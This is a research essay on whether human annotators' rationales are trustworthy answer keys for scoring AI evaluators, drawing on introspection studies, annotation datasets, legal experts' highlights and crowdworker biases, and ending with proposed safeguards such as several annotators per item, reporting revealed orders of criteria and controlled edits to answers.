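Researchers who score order or overlap use the human rationale as an answer key, so any departure from it lowers the evaluator's score. This is fair only if the rationale truthfully explains why the annotator chose the answer, leaves out nothing that mattered, and gives the only good reason for the choice. Researchers can't assume that any of these conditions holds.

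### Do people know why they chose?

Some rationales are not true accounts of why a choice was made, because the person who wrote the rationale didn't make the choice. One example is e-SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, which is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) point out in *In the Eye of the Beholder* that one group of people chose the dataset's labels and another group explained them afterwards. Someone who has to explain a given answer will find a reason for it, whether or not they would have chosen that answer.

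Even the person who made a choice may not know why. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In the best-known experiment, passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they chose the right-most pair far more often than the left-most. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody gave the position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

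Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what could plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would. Such explanations can still be right if the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Accuracy is an obvious reason to prefer a medical answer, so an annotator who was swayed by it will probably mention it. Few annotators would think to mention an answer's confident tone or its position at the top of the screen. But an annotator swayed by tone may also write "accurate", because accuracy is a plausible reason for the choice.

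Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of those studies found clear evidence that people did know what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics who cite the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

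A shopper could truthfully report choosing an item because it seemed softer, without knowing that its position made it seem so. Similarly, an annotator could truthfully write that an answer seemed accurate when its tone created that impression. The rationale would correctly report what the annotator valued, but a change of tone could still change the verdict.

In experiments on *choice blindness*, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Most people don't notice the swap, and some praise features that only the rejected face has. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared explanations of real choices with explanations of swapped ones and found very few differences. A fluent, specific explanation is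 therefore weak evidence that the stated reason produced the choice. But these experiments don't show that ordinary explanations are usually false, and a choice between two similar faces is easier to forget than a choice between a safe answer and a dangerous one.

The order of reasons in a rationale also depends on how much each reason counted. Psychologists who study judgment have long compared the weights people state with the weights their decisions imply. In a typical study, a person judges a few dozen cases, a regression estimates how much each consideration counted, and the person then divides 100 points among the same considerations. In a 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people tend to overstate the weight of minor considerations and understate the weight of the few most important ones. The physicians who chose medicines for pregnant patients followed this pattern. They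 gave seven considerations nearly equal ratings, but one dominated their choices. When stated weights are that close, small errors can change their order.

People may nevertheless know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. In studies published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed each student several sets of weights, including one fitted by regression to that student's own judgments. Many students picked out their own. This suggests that part of the gap between stated and implied weights comes from the difficulty of dividing up points. However, a student could recognise a set by its largest weight alone, so the result is weaker evidence that people know how they rank the criteria that matter less to them.

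### What experts leave out

A rationale can be true but incomplete. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment comparing what expert maths tutors said about their work with what a model inferred from it. Participants who had never tutored maths read short chats that ended with a child's mistake, then wrote the tutor's next message.

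Some participants first read a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. It tells the tutor to identify the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind the strategy. Others read a guide that GPT-4o had derived from 320 chats, each with one reply from a novice and one from an expert. GPT-4o then rated all the new replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the average number of points by which the participants fell short of experts replying to the same mistakes:

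| Guide | Participants | Gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| The experts' own account | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o, without the chats | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o, from the chats, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o, from the chats, with no limit | 91 | −0.088 |

The unrestricted guide from the chats reduced the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' own account did (p < 0.01). Most of this advantage came from caring, where the difference was 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was not significant (p = 0.646). In GPT-4o's guide, tutors begin by acknowledging the student's effort. The experts' guide gives encouragement much less prominence, listing "Encourage the student" as one of ten possible strategies. A rationale could understate a criterion's importance in the same way.

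The study is only indirect evidence about how people rank criteria, because its participants were not ranking them. It also does not clearly show that the experts were bad at explaining themselves. Their guide had three steps, and GPT-4o's guide lost its advantage when it was also limited to three, so much of that advantage may have come from the longer format, with its concrete instructions.

GPT-4o's guide also may not describe what the experts do. In a separate test, replies that GPT-4o wrote with the guide scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies. When GPT-4o used general teaching tips from a college and a university instead, the overall scores were not significantly different, although the guide from the chats did better on usefulness. A guide can evidently raise scores by describing good tutoring in general.

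The scoring is a smaller worry because GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of experienced tutors on caring (rho = 0.787) and moderately on usefulness (rho = 0.541), and a model from another company gave similar results. But the study covers only one subject and one brief task, so we can't tell from it how much a clinician's rationale leaves out.

### More than one good reason

Two people can choose the same answer for different reasons and both be right. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations of natural language inference labels into eight kinds of reasoning, such as relying on word meanings, everyday knowledge, or the fact that the text doesn't mention something. Of 1,002 e-SNLI items, each with three explanations of the same label, 61.2% had explanations of more than one kind. In one item, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't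 usually wear the two together, and the other said that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

e-SNLI's annotators were explaining labels they had been given, so they may have searched for reasons to fit those labels. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, therefore applied the same eight categories to two datasets in which people explained their own labels. When all four annotators chose the same label, any two of them gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. In the second dataset, the figure was still 54% for items where the four annotators had used all three labels, so agreement on the label was a poor guide to agreement on the reason.

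Annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label, a more dependable pattern than the reverse. This is partly because some kinds of reason point to a particular label. For example, a person who reasons that the text doesn't mention something will usually choose the neutral label. Criteria such as accuracy and clarity have no such link to a verdict, so two annotators who share a criterion may disagree more often than these figures suggest.

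One person's reasons can also change with the material. Riedler and colleagues had the same five annotators judge a statement first against a written caption and later against the photograph that the caption described. They examined 850 pairs of explanations from the items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. Annotators kept the label and gave a similar reason in 234 pairs, and kept the label but changed the reason in 157. The photograph contained new evidence, so changing the reason wasn't inconsistent, but it does mean that a rationale is specific to the material the annotator saw. If researchers shorten an answer or change its layout, they can't assume that the old rationale still applies, even if the verdict does.

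Even experts can disagree about which words support a judgment. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two human rights lawyers to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each alleged violation, the lawyers predicted the court's decision and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across 76 alleged violations, the mean kappa between their highlights was 0.24, and it exceeded 0.4 in 13.

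Some of this disagreement has little to do with legal reasoning. Kappa compared the highlights word by word, so it fell if one lawyer marked a sentence and the other marked the whole paragraph. One lawyer marked 485 words per judgment on average, and the other marked 373. Unclear instructions also lowered agreement. The right to a fair trial has many parts, and the lawyers didn't know which part the applicant had relied on, so kappa averaged only 0.15 for that right, compared with 0.26 for the others. The lawyers would probably have agreed more if the question had been more precise.

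Xu and colleagues report that the lawyers' choices of passages agreed more when they predicted different outcomes (kappa 0.34) than when they predicted the same one (0.23). But according to the paper's description of its coding, the higher figure belongs to the matching predictions, so the result could be the other way round.

The models in the same study had a kappa of about 0.09 to 0.12 with the lawyers, while the lawyers had a kappa of 0.24 with each other. Xu and colleagues warn that such models "might be right for the wrong reasons". That may be so, but the models' low agreement with the lawyers is weaker evidence against them than it would be if the lawyers had agreed perfectly with each other.

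### When the human order is the fault

Annotators can also share a bad habit, so their agreement doesn't show that their judgments are right. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and a different group to mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less.

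As with an AI evaluator, a low weight for accuracy can mean that people don't care about errors or that they don't notice them. Factual errors were hard to spot, and annotators agreed on them less (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on refusals (0.94). Unreliable marks also lower a regression weight, so the study may have underestimated how much people cared about facts. It also can't show how much harmful content mattered to them, since fewer than 1% of the texts contained any.

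A second experiment supports the explanation that people missed the errors. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or hesitantly, then checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in the assertive answers. Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. An annotator could therefore sincerely put accuracy first and still choose a confident answer without noticing that it is false.

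The models and exact weights in that study are long out of date, but more recent work points to a similar problem. In their 2026 study of AI-written data analyses, Sun, Huang and colleagues found that users often chose the analysis with better charts over the one that three evaluators considered more correct.

If a human ranking is faulty, an evaluator that matches it will have the same fault. Suppose the sensible order is ABCDE, where D is clarity, but annotators' verdicts put clarity first, giving DABCE. An evaluator with the annotators' order gets a tau of 1 and will approve clear but false advice about ibuprofen. An evaluator that ranks the criteria ABCDE would be safer for the patient but gets a tau of only 0.4, so training evaluators to raise this score would make them worse.

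### Why rationales are still worth collecting

The best argument for human rationales is that they can expose an evaluator's bad reasons even if they leave out some good ones. If an evaluator prefers the kinder reply because it has a bulleted list, we can see the problem without a perfect ranking of human criteria, because no sensible annotator would give that reason.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. It did reasonably well, with an F1 of 0.77. They then used two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the passages that had supposedly driven its predictions. By the usual automatic measure, MaRC's passages preserved the model's confidence much better than random ones did (0.61 against 0.25).

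A legal expert who read only the extracted passages judged that, in seven of ten cases for MaRC and nine of ten for ISR, they neither supported a violation nor contained enough information to establish one. Many were fragments such as "family . 12 . on 15". The expert also read passages that another lawyer had selected from the same cases, which the paper describes as far more sufficient.

The extraction methods could have misrepresented the model's reasons, so this doesn't prove that the reasons were bad. The automatic measures disagreed on which method was better. But without a lawyer's judgment, people might have concluded from the scores alone that the model had sound legal reasons.

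The two lawyers in the study by Xu and colleagues often highlighted different words when they worked separately. Namazov and colleagues instead asked one lawyer whether another's selection was good enough, which allows for several good answers. This suggests that experts would be better used to judge whether an evaluator's reason is acceptable, so that the evaluator isn't penalized for a valid reason they hadn't thought of.

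Another argument for rationales is that ordinary annotators can write a 30-word comment in a minute or two, while a revealed order requires many verdicts. Expert rationales take more time and money. Namazov and colleagues could afford only ten cases because the expert work cost thousands of euros. During training, each of their experts spent about an hour on every decision.

Asking for reasons may also improve the verdicts. An annotator who has to justify a choice might read more carefully, and a reason that makes no sense can reveal a mistaken label. Hong and colleagues describe one dataset, VariErr, that uses explanations to find such mistakes. It contains 1,933 explanations and 7,732 human judgments of whether they are valid, four for each explanation. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it doesn't show that annotators make fewer of them when they have to explain themselves. They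 could even be pushed towards the verdict that is easiest to explain. Researchers can test the effect of asking for reasons by having a random half of the annotators give verdicts alone, then comparing both halves with answers that experts have checked.

### Safeguards

Several people should judge each item and explain their own choices. Suppose one annotator in five would give a particular valid reason. That reason will be absent from a set of three rationales 51% of the time, from a set of five 33% of the time, and from a set of ten 11% of the time. If an evaluator gives a reason that none of the rationales contain, a person should therefore check it before counting it as wrong.

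When the annotators' orders differ, researchers should report the evaluator's best match with any single annotator as well as its tau with the consensus. In the earlier example, one of the three annotators ranked the criteria BACED, another ranked them ACDBE, and the consensus was ABCDE. An evaluator that ranks them BACED has a tau of only 0.6 with the consensus but agrees perfectly with the first annotator. If that annotator's view is reasonable, a score of 0.6 underrates the evaluator.

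The best match needs its own baseline, because more annotators give the evaluator more chances to match one by luck. If the annotators' orders are unrelated to one another, a random order of five criteria has an average best tau of 0.35 with three annotators and 0.47 with five. Researchers can also apply the leave-one-out test to best matches.

Researchers should report the order of criteria that annotators' verdicts reveal beside the order annotators state. If annotators say ABCDE but their verdicts follow DABCE, an evaluator that copies their verdicts has a tau of 1 with the revealed order and 0.4 with the stated one. An evaluator that follows ABCDE has a tau of 0.4 with the revealed order and 1 with the stated one. These scores don't establish which evaluator is better, but researchers can see from the gap that people don't judge as they say they do. Experts can then check the facts in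 the disputed answers to see whether this leads to harm. One person seldom judges enough cases for a reliable regression, so researchers may have to pool verdicts from people whose priorities differ. When annotators do judge enough cases, researchers could repeat Reilly and Doherty's test and ask each one to pick out their own weights.

Finally, researchers can edit the answers to test whether a criterion annotators name changes their verdicts. Suppose annotators reject the short ibuprofen answer and give accuracy as the reason. The researchers correct its false statement, change nothing else, and show the pair to the same annotators some weeks later among other cases. They also show some unedited pairs again, because people sometimes change their minds for no apparent reason.

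If many more annotators choose the short answer once its false statement is corrected, accuracy mattered as they said. If they still reject it, their rationale may have been false, or the failure to mention the pharmacist may have been enough for them to reject it. Two more versions can separate these explanations, one that mentions the pharmacist but keeps the false statement and one that fixes both faults. If annotators choose only the version that fixes both, either fault was enough for a rejection, and their rationale was true but incomplete.

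The edits should also cover features that the rationales don't mention. Researchers could make the short answer sound more hesitant without changing its advice and see whether fewer people choose it. They can then give the evaluator the same edits and compare how often each edit changes the evaluator's verdict and the annotators' verdicts. The rationales only suggest which edits to try, so a false or incomplete one can lead researchers to waste an edit but can't lead them to mark a sound evaluator wrong.
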